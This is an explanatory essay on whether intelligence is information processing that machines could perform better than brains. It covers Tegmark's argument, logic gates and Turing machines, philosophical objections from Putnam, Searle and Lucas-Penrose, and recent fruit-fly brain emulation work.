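# Why intelligence need not be confined to brains, and how far it could exceed ours

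## What is claimed, and the ideas the claim rests on

Many computer scientists, physicists and philosophers regard intelligence as something that a physical system does with information. Brains are one such system, and machines could be another. Some of them add that machines could be far more intelligent than any person. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, summarized this view in a 2017 interview with Nadja Oertelt, *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*. Tegmark said that intelligence is "a certain kind of information processing" that elementary particles carry out as they move, and that no law of physics stops people from building machines more intelligent than themselves in all ways. This suggested to him that "we've only seen the tip of the intelligence iceberg".

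The statement combines three claims: that intelligence is information processing, that physics allows machines to do it better than people, and that the room for improvement is very large. A person can accept one without accepting the next. Someone might agree, for instance, that better minds than ours are possible but expect them to be only a little better.

Tegmark had made much the same case three years earlier in a newspaper article about the film *Transcendence*, written with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" to perform more advanced computations than the particles in human brains do. They gave this as their reason for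 claiming that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved". But it shows at most that the brain is not the limit, and there could still be a limit above it. Tegmark himself thinks there is one, and has written at length about the bounds physics sets on any intelligence.

### The basic terms

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. He illustrates the definition with a household robot that has no goals of its own. When its owner asks for an Italian dinner, the robot looks up recipes, finds the nearest supermarket, buys the ingredients and cooks a good meal. By this definition the robot is intelligent even though the goal was its owner's, and it would be no less intelligent if the goal were wicked.

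Since there are many possible goals, the definition gives no single score like an IQ. Tegmark sees no sensible answer to whether a program that plays only chess is more intelligent than one that plays only Go. He does accept that system A is more intelligent than system B if A is at least as good as B at every goal and better at one or more. This ordering can rank a machine above a person, but it has no unit for measuring how far above, which is what the iceberg claim is about. Researchers have proposed formal measures that do supply a number.

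Information processing, or computation, means following a rule to change physical states that stand for something, so that inputs lead to suitable outputs. If someone types 7 into a calculator and presses the squaring key, electrical states that stand for 7 change into states that stand for 49. Mathematicians call such a rule a function. Squaring is a simple function, but a machine that could compute the best move from any chess position would win championships, and one that could compute the best shares to buy from the world's financial data would make its owner very rich. Tegmark connects computing to intelligence by arguing that a machine that can carry out complicated enough functions can reach complicated goals.

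The calculator can do only what its makers wired into it, but a phone can calculate, play chess or translate, given the right program. The phone is a universal computer, which means it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a very simple machine can be a universal computer. Time and memory still matter in practice, since a phone might need many centuries for a job that a large data centre finishes in an afternoon.

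A process is substrate-independent if it depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. Suppose a person emails a document to a friend, who prints it. The document stays the same as it changes from magnetised spots on a hard drive to electric charges in the computer's working memory, then to radio waves, pulses of laser light in a fibre, and finally molecules on paper. Tegmark (2017) adds in *Substrate-Independence* that such a process still needs some material. Sound can travel through any gas, and through liquids and solids, but not through empty space. The equation for the wave also includes one property of the material, the speed at which waves move through it. Similarly, the answer to a sum does not depend on the computer chip, but the chip does affect how much time and energy the calculation takes.

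Philosophers have long debated a closely related idea called multiple realizability. The Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) compares a mind to a watch, which counts as a watch because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the standard example. According to the thesis, pain could be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer, or a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. Some philosophers doubt the thesis. It is also broader than Tegmark's argument requires, because it covers feelings such as pain, and his argument is about abilities.

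That difference is the reason for keeping intelligence and consciousness apart. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it feels like to see red or taste coffee. A machine might be very capable and feel nothing. Tegmark gives the example of a driverless car. Whether the car has experiences makes no difference to a pedestrian it hits. The philosopher David Chalmers draws the same line more formally in *The Singularity* (2010), where he stipulates that intelligence is to be measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. John Searle and Ned Block, philosophers who argued that a system could copy human behaviour and still lack a mind, can accept this stipulation and still deny that such a system understands anything. Tegmark also believes that consciousness is substrate-independent, but his claims about ability do not depend on that belief. However, if experience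 guides behaviour in some way that no machine can reproduce, a machine without experience would also lack some abilities. Chalmers thinks the evidence for this is thin, though he does not regard the matter as settled.

### The argument in five steps

Chalmers recommends putting speculative arguments into numbered premises, because an opponent can then see which premise to deny and what denying it costs. In that form, the case behind Tegmark's statement goes as follows:

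1. Intelligence is information processing.
2. Information processing does not depend on the material that carries it out.
3. No physical law makes the human brain the best arrangement of matter for it.
4. So better arrangements are possible.
5. Humans are far below the best.

If intelligence is information processing (step 1), and information processing can go on in any suitable material (step 2), then so can intelligence. This follows as long as "information processing" means the same thing in both steps, but it is easy to switch meanings without noticing. In a loose sense, whatever a brain does between receiving light at the eye and moving the hand is information processing, which makes step 1 nearly true by definition. Step 2 uses a narrower sense, the kind of rule-following that any universal computer could carry out. In a reply to Chalmers published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging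 Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci accepts that intelligence comes from the activity of a physical brain but suggests that it may not be algorithmic in the way computer programs are. Anyone who agrees with him can accept step 1 in the loose sense and reject it in the narrow one.

Chalmers answers doubts of this sort by noting that the argument for superhuman machines does not require them to be computers in the narrow sense. If brains use some physical process that no program captures, engineers could try to build devices that use it too. The answer also shows that step 4 does not depend entirely on step 2. Even if only living tissue could think, some other arrangement of it might think better than ours, and Chalmers lists genetic, pharmacological and surgical enhancement of the brain among the possible routes to greater intelligence.

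Step 3 is less obvious than it looks. No law of physics states that brains are best, but general laws can still imply a ceiling, the best performance possible for any system. The second law of thermodynamics, for example, isn't specifically about steam engines, yet it caps the share of heat that any engine can turn into work. To establish step 3 properly, someone has to derive the ceiling from the laws and then see how close the brain comes to it. The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris points out in a talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, that there are only atoms inside a human head, so atoms can evidently produce general intelligence. This proves that matter can reach the human level, but it doesn't show whether higher levels are possible.

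If step 3 is true, step 4 follows. The laws of physics determine which arrangements of matter are possible, so if those laws do not make the brain the most intelligent arrangement, some permitted arrangement is more intelligent. "Possible" here means only that physical law permits it, which is a much weaker claim than that it can be built. The physicist David Deutsch tries to connect the two with a general principle, quoted in the newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light*, that any transformation of physical objects is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable given the right knowledge". In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch gives the example of a simple fusion reactor, which was beyond the technology of the day although physicists were confident that no law ruled it out. The example supports the principle, but it also shows how long people can know that something is permitted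 without being able to make it. We cannot infer from the principle how soon the right knowledge will arrive, or whether it will arrive at all.

Tegmark is aware of this gap and illustrates it in *Life 3.0*. In theory, a large enough neural network, a web of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells, can compute any function. But there are 256 to the power of a million possible black-and-white pictures with a million pixels and 256 possible shades per pixel. An arbitrary rule that assigns each picture a probability of showing a cat would need that many entries, vastly more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any network that could fit inside the universe must therefore fail at almost every function. Real networks of modest size still tell cats from dogs quite well, because the functions people care about are a tiny and unusually simple subset of all functions. People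 had to build the networks to find this out, because the theorem did not guarantee success and the arithmetic did not rule it out.

In a podcast interview by Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution...*, Tegmark said that superhuman machines are of course possible, that the open question is how long they will take, and that engineers need not understand the brain first. Engineers built aeroplanes about a century before anyone built a convincing mechanical bird, because an aeroplane does not have to assemble itself or run on as little energy as a bird. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks neuroscience must come first, but it does not rule out another possibility that Chalmers mentions, that humans sit at a local maximum, a point from which no easy path leads to anything more intelligent. Chalmers finds that implausible but does not claim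 to have excluded it.

The widest gap in the argument is between steps 4 and 5. Step 4 amounts to the claim that the ceiling on performance at a task is higher than the best human performance. Step 5 claims that it is much higher, which does not follow from the first four steps. For some tasks, even the smaller claim is false. A careful child never loses at noughts and crosses, so even the most intelligent machine could only draw against that child. On other tasks, people may already be near the ceiling. More processing does not always help either, since no computer, however fast, can do better than even odds at calling a fair coin before the toss.

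The advocates' own wording shows that step 5 is a separate commitment. Tegmark told Wiblin that it would take "hubris" to think humans "the most optimized quark blobs possible", but this appeal to modesty supports only step 4. Harris makes step 5 one of his three assumptions, that people do not stand on a peak of intelligence "or anywhere near it, likely", and calls it the crucial insight. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, omits the "likely" when listing the assumptions. Chalmers writes that "on the face of it" human processing is unlikely to be close to the physical limits. That is a judgement of plausibility about processing, and improvements in processing may or may not lead to better results at a given task.

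The word "far" raises a further difficulty because it depends on a scale. Chalmers points out that an argument for an enormous rise in intelligence can succeed on one measure and fail on a rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one. He suggests that we can drop the general notion of intelligence and speak instead of particular capacities, such as programming or doing science. Step 5 then becomes many smaller questions about how much human performance could be exceeded at each kind of task, and the answers may differ. Answering them requires evidence about what physics and mathematics permit, how machines have fared against the best people, and whether people already perform some important tasks almost as well as possible.

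### Four positions

People who have written on the subject fall roughly into four camps, which part at different steps.

- Some hold that intelligence is information processing in any suitable material; they accept steps 1 and 2, usually go on to accept 3 and 4, and can leave step 5 open.
- Some hold that intelligence needs a living body, or something else that no computer has, and they deny step 1 or step 2.
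- Some, Tegmark and Harris among them, hold that humans are far below the best possible mind; they accept all five steps, and so think that physics allows superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans across almost all cognitive tasks.
- Some hold that little lies above human intelligence, at least in the tasks that matter most; they can accept steps 1 to 4 and deny step 5.

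## The case that intelligence is information processing in any suitable material

Anyone who holds this view has to explain how unintelligent atoms can form something intelligent. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark splits the problem into remembering, computing and learning, and argues that ordinary matter can do all three.

### Remembering and computing

An object can store information if it has several states that last. Tegmark gives the example of a ball on a hilly surface with sixteen valleys. The ball rolls to the bottom of a valley and stays there, so its position can stand for any number from 1 to 16. Small knocks don't dislodge it because they supply too little energy to lift it out of the valley. A name engraved in a gold ring lasts for the same reason, while a name traced on a pond disappears within a second. Four balls with two valleys each have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 joint states, so they store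 as much as the one ball with sixteen valleys. Engineers can therefore build any memory out of two-state parts that hold one bit each.

A surface like this can also complete a memory from a fragment. Suppose one valley has its lowest point at 3.14159 and no other valley is nearby. Someone who remembers only that pi is close to 3 can put the ball at 3, and it will roll to 3.14159. The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 that a network of simple model neurons has a surface like this with many valleys. Such a network can hold about 138 memories per thousand neurons before they start to get mixed up. Human recall works similarly. The first few words of a famous speech tend to bring back the rest.

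To compute, matter has to change from one memory state to another according to a rule. One very simple rule is NAND, which takes in two bits and outputs 0 only when both are 1. Tegmark makes a NAND gate from a battery, an electromagnet and three switches. Two of the switches are wired in series with the magnet, so current reaches it only when both are closed, and the magnet then pulls the third switch open. If a closed switch stands for 1 and an open one for 0, the third switch gives the NAND of the other two. Chip makers get the same result with transistors.

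An idealised nerve cell can also act as a NAND gate. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a model neuron that at any moment either fires (1) or stays silent (0). In the usual textbook version, the neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum reaches a threshold. In the original version, a single active inhibitory input was enough to silence the cell. Take a textbook neuron with two inputs, a weight of −1 on each, and a threshold of −1.5. With both inputs off the sum is 0, and with one on it is −1. Both sums are above the threshold, so the neuron fires. With both inputs on the sum is −2, so the neuron stays silent, as a NAND gate would.

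Now consider XOR, the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No single neuron of this type can compute it. To stay silent when both inputs are off, the neuron would need a threshold above 0. To fire for either input alone, it would need each weight to be at least as large as the threshold. But then the two weights together would certainly exceed the threshold, and the neuron would fire when both inputs were on, which is wrong. Four NAND neurons can do what one cannot, as long as the inputs hold steady while the signals pass through:

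| A | B | Unit 1: A NAND B | Unit 2: A NAND unit 1 | Unit 3: B NAND unit 1 | Unit 4 (output): unit 2 NAND unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

None of the four units computes XOR on its own, so the ability comes from the wiring. The table stays the same if transistors or Tegmark's magnets and switches replace the neurons.

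NAND gates alone can compute any Boolean function, meaning any rule that turns a fixed number of bits into one bit. Feeding the same bit into both inputs of a NAND gate flips it, which gives NOT. A NAND gate followed by a NOT gives AND, and a NAND gate with a NOT on each input gives OR. Any Boolean function can be written as a finite table of inputs and outputs. For each row that ends in 1, an engineer can build an AND circuit that outputs 1 only for that row's inputs, and then join these circuits with ORs. A function with several output bits needs one such circuit per bit.

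This recipe guarantees that a circuit exists but, as with the cat pictures, the circuit may be impractically large. A better arrangement can make it much smaller. Tegmark and his student David Rolnick showed that multiplying *n* numbers takes 2<sup>n</sup> neurons in a single layer but only about 4*n* in a network with many layers. For thirty numbers, that is about a billion neurons against 120.

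A circuit of this kind has no memory, because its output depends only on its present inputs. Two NAND gates are enough to make a memory. The output of each gate feeds one input of the other, and the two remaining inputs are normally held at 1. Like the ball with two valleys, the pair can rest in either of two states, with the first gate on and the second off, or the reverse. Setting a gate's remaining input to 0 for a moment turns that gate on and the other off, and they stay that way after the input returns to 1. With memory, a circuit can count, keep its place in a list of instructions, and use one multiplier a million times instead of needing a million multipliers.

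### Turing's universal machine

Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, published before anyone had built an electronic computer, started from a person calculating with pencil and paper. That person can distinguish only a limited number of symbols, be in a limited number of states of mind, and look at a small part of the page at once. Turing's machine has the same limits. It has a tape divided into squares and a finite table of instructions. Given the machine's current state and the symbol on the current square, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

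Since the table is finite, someone can write it out as a string of symbols and put that string on the tape of another machine. Turing designed a universal machine, which reads any such string and carries out the steps of the machine it describes. To give it a new ability, people only have to change what is on the tape.

The result has limits. The universal machine needs an unlimited supply of tape, which no real computer has. Turing also proved that no machine can answer certain well-defined questions in every case, such as whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. And the proof covers only machines of Turing's type. The Church–Turing thesis is the further claim that such machines can compute anything a person could work out by following rules. It is strongly supported because other mathematicians defined computation in very different ways and all ended up with the same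 set of functions. But nobody can prove it mathematically, because "following rules" isn't a mathematical term. It is a separate question whether a Turing machine could imitate every physical process, including those in the brain. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks it could not.

### Learning

A calculator does not get better with practice. To learn, matter must rearrange itself so that it computes the desired function better, simply by obeying the laws of physics. Tegmark's example is again a ball, this time on a flat surface of soft clay. If people keep placing the ball at the same few positions, its weight gradually presses valleys into the clay there. A ball placed nearby then rolls to one of those positions, so the clay has learned them.

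Brains may do something comparable. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when two neighbouring neurons often fire at the same time, the connection between them grows stronger. Hopfield's network can store complex memories using only this rule. Today's artificial networks mostly use more elaborate rules, which adjust each connection slightly to reduce the network's error, but these are also fixed procedures with no intelligence of their own. Nobody knows exactly which rules brains follow, though Tegmark sees no sign that they break any physical law.

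### Why the material might not matter

Tegmark compares computation to waves to make this independence from the material seem less strange. A wave can cross a lake while the water mostly bobs up and down. A surfer cares about a wave's position and height and hardly at all about its molecules, just as two programmers hunting for a bug don't discuss transistors. Tegmark also points out that physicists found and used the wave equation long before they knew that molecules exist. Similarly, engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and then with integrated circuits, and computation became about a million million million times cheaper over a century without anyone having to change the software.

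The comparison shows that some processes are independent of their material, but not that intelligence is one of them. Digestion, for example, depends on its material, since even an accurate computer model of a stomach digests no food. A computer model of a calculator, however, does real arithmetic. The question is whether intelligence is more like digestion or arithmetic. If intelligence means the ability to reach goals, much of it looks like arithmetic, because a good chess move or a correct proof is equally good wherever it comes from. Some goals, such as cooking dinner, also require hands and a stove, but a machine could have those too.

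The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion from biology in 1967. He argued against the theory that each kind of mental state is a certain physical and chemical state of the brain. People get hungry, and octopuses apparently do too, though their nervous systems evolved separately from ours and look very different. If hunger has a different chemistry in the two animals, it cannot be identical to either chemistry. Putnam suggested defining a mental state instead by its role: what causes it, what behaviour it leads to, and which other states tend to follow it. Turing's instruction table defines the states of a machine in the same way.

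William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that Putnam had compared a coarse description of mental states with a fine description of brains. "Hunger" is a broad term, and if we describe brains equally broadly, different species may turn out to share the relevant brain state. Neuroscientists do match brain areas across species and learn from the comparison. This is a serious problem for Putnam's theory of mental states, but less of one for a claim about abilities, since people and computers can both play excellent chess even if they have no mental state in common.

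The neuroscientist David Marr offered a tidier way to say what two such systems share. His 1982 book *Vision* distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, using a cash register as an example. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. It adds, because addition fits how we think prices should combine (the order of the items makes no difference, and buying nothing costs nothing). The middle level covers how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level covers the physical parts, such as wheels or transistors. A child doing the sum on paper may share the top two levels with the cash register but nothing at the bottom level.

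Marr thought the levels were somewhat connected, because some procedures suit some materials better. A brain has slow parts and a vast number of connections, which favours procedures that do many things at once. Still, the distinction clarifies how much each side of this debate needs to show. To match a person's abilities, a machine has to match the top level, but it can use a different procedure. Brain emulation aims to copy the middle level too.

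### The objection that a rock runs every program

Putnam later turned against the view that the mind is like a program, and in 1988 he gave an argument that threatens the notion of physical computation. Suppose a program with no inputs goes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock also goes through four states in that time, since its atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", then the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any other sequence. John Searle made the same point by arguing that the wall behind his desk must contain some pattern of moving molecules that matches the word processor WordStar. If this is right, then "the brain computes" is true but trivial, and it can't explain why brains are intelligent and rocks are not.

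David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the right states must follow from the inputs that did not occur, as well as from those that did. The NAND gate, for example, receives only one pair of inputs on any one occasion, say 1 and 1, and outputs 0. Anyone can pick three spots on a rock and label them 1, 1 and 0. But if someone had changed the gate's first input to 0, its output would have changed to 1, whereas changing the rock at the first spot would have had no particular effect on the third. The rock counts as a gate only if the states of the first two spots cause the third to match the table in all four rows.

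Chalmers noticed that this condition is still too weak for programs without inputs, because an object could meet it just by containing a clock and a dial. So he added a second condition, which very few objects meet by accident, that separate parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the object. In the XOR circuit, for example, four distinct things must take the places of the four units, each responding to the correct neighbours.

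The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini answers the objection differently. He holds that a computer is a mechanism whose function is to compute, as a heart's function is to pump blood. A calculator that gives 48 for the square of 7 has malfunctioned, whereas a rock can't malfunction because it has no function. This fits how engineers and biologists talk. But if functions depend on a thing's history, it oddly implies that a perfect copy of a calculator formed by chance would not be a computer, even though it would do sums equally well. For questions about ability, Chalmers's conditions seem to be the ones that matter.

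Neither reply assigns exactly one computation to every object. If an engineer relabels the voltages in a NAND gate so that high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same hardware becomes a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. But this only allows two labelings of one fixed pattern of causes, which is much weaker than the claim that a wall runs every program ever written. The choice of labeling also doesn't change what the gate can do in a larger machine.

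Piccinini's view also has a consequence that is less helpful to Tegmark. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar have argued that brains compute in a general sense, but that nerve signals are neither strings of digits, like those in a laptop, nor the smoothly varying quantities of an analogue computer. If so, step 1 is true only in its loose version. A digital machine might still imitate neurons closely enough to have the same abilities, but someone would have to show that separately.

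### Copying a brain

Chalmers's emulation argument is one way of trying to show it. As Chalmers sets it out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be an artificial intelligence of at least human level.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be such an intelligence before long.

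"Before long" means within centuries, though disasters, a lack of interest or a deliberate decision to stop might prevent it. Chalmers supports the first premise by appealing to biology. Every organ, including the brain, seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws. For the second, he argues that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can emulate any machine made of them. The third is close to a definition, since an emulation approximately reproduces the brain's patterns of behaviour, and he has chosen to measure intelligence by behaviour.

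The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Even if a computer could in principle track every molecule in a brain, people might not manage it within centuries. The premise is plausible mainly if most of the molecular detail does not matter, so that a much coarser model would behave the same, and experiments are needed to find out whether that is true.

The argument also supports only the possibility of human-level intelligence. Chalmers points out that, beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. An emulation could run on faster hardware or in large groups, and researchers could experiment on it in ways they can't with a living brain. But any claim that minds far better than ours are possible needs other support.

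A thought experiment supports the same conclusion without a scanner. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes replacing parts of the brain gradually. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron with an electronic device that sends out the same signals in response to the same inputs. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they respond as before, and the person's behaviour doesn't change. The surgeons then replace the remaining neurons one by one until no living neuron is left. If no single replacement changes how the person acts, the fully electronic person talks, plans and solves problems as well as before.

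Philosophers mostly use this story to ask what would happen to the person's consciousness. If the device is possible, the conclusion about behaviour is hard to avoid. But that is a demanding assumption, because real neurons also release chemicals that spread to cells they are not connected to, and they grow new connections and lose old ones. The device would have to do all of this as well, or at least have the same effect on its neighbours. It could be imperfect, since living neurons are noisy and some die without anyone noticing, but it might still have to be very good, because small errors in billions of devices could add up.

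### How far emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

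By this standard nobody has fully emulated any animal's brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring about ten times. Models now link its nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, and reproduce some basic behaviours. But scientists have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once. In the larval zebrafish they have recorded about 80 percent of the brain, though usually too slowly to detect individual nerve impulses. Without more complete and detailed recordings, it is difficult to tell whether a model that behaves like the animal also works like it internally.

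Most of the recent progress has been with the fruit fly. In September 2026 a team from the Janelia research campus, Google and other institutions published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, covering more than 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. Programmers quickly connected it to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

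These demonstrations are less impressive than they look. Mineault (2026) examined several in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber was overtrained on a single track, failed on others and made little use of its visual input. In some other projects, people had trained a flexible program on top of the fly's wiring, and that program could have performed the task with almost any wiring underneath.

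A lifelike walk is no evidence that a model has captured how an animal's brain works. In *The digital sphinx*, Bingni Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of the worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network between the two to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements that imitated those of real flies. The result walked very much like a fly, although the researchers describe it as "biologically meaningless".

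One way round the problem is to build a model without training it, and Philip Shiu and colleagues did this in 2024 with an earlier map of the fly's brain. As Mineault explains, a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each link by multiplying the number of connections by a single constant, which they tuned. The model was crude, but it predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions.

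In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used the same settings for a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 model neurons, and put the network into a simulated body. In arenas with walls and sources of odour, the virtual fly reached 95 percent of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring so that each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, the fly reached only 18 percent, which suggests that much of its success depends on the particular pattern of connections.

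How much the network does is less clear than those percentages suggest. The team wrote by hand the rule that turns the fly towards or away from a smell, and the model of the body produced the stepping movements. For steering by smell, the network mainly supplied one number, which set how strongly the fly should approach or avoid the smell. When the researchers removed the brain region that produces this number and used a constant instead, the fly still reached every source in a test arena. The wiring therefore seems to have determined that the fly should approach the smell, while the hand-written rule did the steering.

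The tests that Minnick and colleagues ran without a body are cleaner evidence. They stimulated neurons with known roles and checked whether the signal reached the right place. Activating the sugar sensors set off the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and adding a bitter taste suppressed it, as in a real fly. Neurons that detect an approaching object set off the cell that triggers escape. Both responses disappeared when they shuffled the wiring. In all, seven of the fifteen pathways passed every test.

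In the model, the escape cell failed to set off the muscle neuron that makes the fly jump, because the map includes only the chemical connection between them. In a living fly, they also have an electrical one. When the researchers added a strong enough link by hand, the muscle neuron fired once for each impulse from the escape cell. At least in this case, the model had to specify that a signal gets through and how strongly, but not whether it travels chemically or electrically.

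The team also tried to teach the fly to avoid a smell by weakening certain connections whenever the smell came with a simulated punishment. After training, none of the 20 virtual flies went to the source of the smell, but punishment without any smell had the same effect, so the flies had not learned about the smell itself. The cause was that one group of neurons in the model affected other cells far too strongly, which kept many of the cells that represent smells firing when there was no smell. After the researchers cut the strength of those neurons' connections to 15 percent of the original, punishment alone no longer had an effect, and the flies learned to avoid the smell only when it came with punishment. The wiring map alone was therefore not enough for learning, but correcting one class of connections made a large difference.

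Nothing comparable exists for mammals. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped densely is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, roughly 0.2 percent of the brain by volume. Models of mouse and human brains can be very large, but their makers have to infer most of the wiring from statistics, and Zanichelli and colleagues class them as proofs of concept. The whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging all of it would cost 200 to 300 million dollars, and that having people correct the computer's tracing errors would cost another 7 to 21 billion. Better tracing software has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for pieces of about a cubic millimetre.

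Many of the people involved now expect a human brain to be emulated eventually. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it a few decades away. Recording a brain's activity is probably harder than mapping its structure, because a preserved brain can be imaged for as long as necessary, but recording requires a live animal. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon record every cell in a brain as large as a mouse's. Modellers would then have to work out how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably, even in the fly.

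## The case that intelligence needs a living body or something no computer has

Opponents of this view believe that a program lacks something that brains or living bodies have. They disagree about what it is and about what a machine without it could not do. Some deny only that the machine would understand anything, some say it could never perform as well as a person, and others object to just one way of building it. If intelligence is the ability to reach goals, only the claims about performance directly challenge the idea that machines could be more intelligent than people.

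### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

A formal system consists of a list of axioms and a list of rules for deriving other statements from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system that includes simple arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "G cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, then G would be false, and the system would also contradict itself. So a consistent system, one that never proves both a statement and its opposite, cannot prove G, which means that G is true.

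The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that this refuted the idea that minds are machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, which people could write down as axioms and rules.
2. So the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
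3. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot produce the system's G.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but Lucas replies that this makes a new machine with a new G. Even a machine programmed to add one G after another has a G that it cannot prove. Alan Turing had objected that beating one machine in this way is a petty triumph, because some other machine could answer the question. Lucas responds that he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior.

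So the argument rules out very little. Lucas grants that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and calls the question it fails on "niggling, even trivial". Under Tegmark's strict ordering, failing one such question would keep the machine from counting as more intelligent than a person. It could still be a superintelligence, which does not have to outperform people at every task.

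Most critics reject step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G, a person also has to know that the system is consistent. If the system is meant to capture that person's own reasoning, they have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if people are machines, they have no advantage over the machine that Lucas wants them to outdo. Hilary Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the argument doesn't apply.

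Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them. An inconsistent system can prove anything, but sane people won't assert just anything. He also thought we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out, we might have to assume this and still be wrong. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent.

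Even if people are consistent, they may not be able to construct G for their own minds. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that constructing G requires detailed knowledge of the system's rules, and the rules of a human mind may be too complicated for anyone to write down. C. H. Whiteley had shown in 1962 that Lucas was in a similar position to the machine, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, and nobody would conclude from this that he has a different kind of mind.

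Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and revised it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning, and let F′ be F plus the statement that F does so. The mathematician knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning it never leads to a falsehood. If F captures that reasoning, she also knows that F′ is sound and that its Gödel statement is true. But F′ cannot prove that statement, even though F′ was supposed to include everything she can work out. Penrose concludes that no such F exists.

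David Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the claim that she knows her reasoning to be sound. Mathematicians make mistakes. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody found the error until 1890. Penrose answered that such errors can be corrected, and that the argument is only about truths that mathematicians regard as unassailable. McDermott found this notion too vague, and it is hard to see how mathematicians could be certain that everything they have ever regarded as unassailable is true.

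### Penrose's quantum brain

If no computer can reproduce mathematical reasoning, and brains are physical, then something in the brain must follow laws that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum physics doesn't provide such laws, because a quantum computer could do some calculations much faster than a conventional one but can't compute any function that Turing's machines cannot. So Penrose proposed that a future revision of quantum theory will include non-computable processes, and that brains use these processes in microtubules, hollow cylinders that help cells keep their shape.

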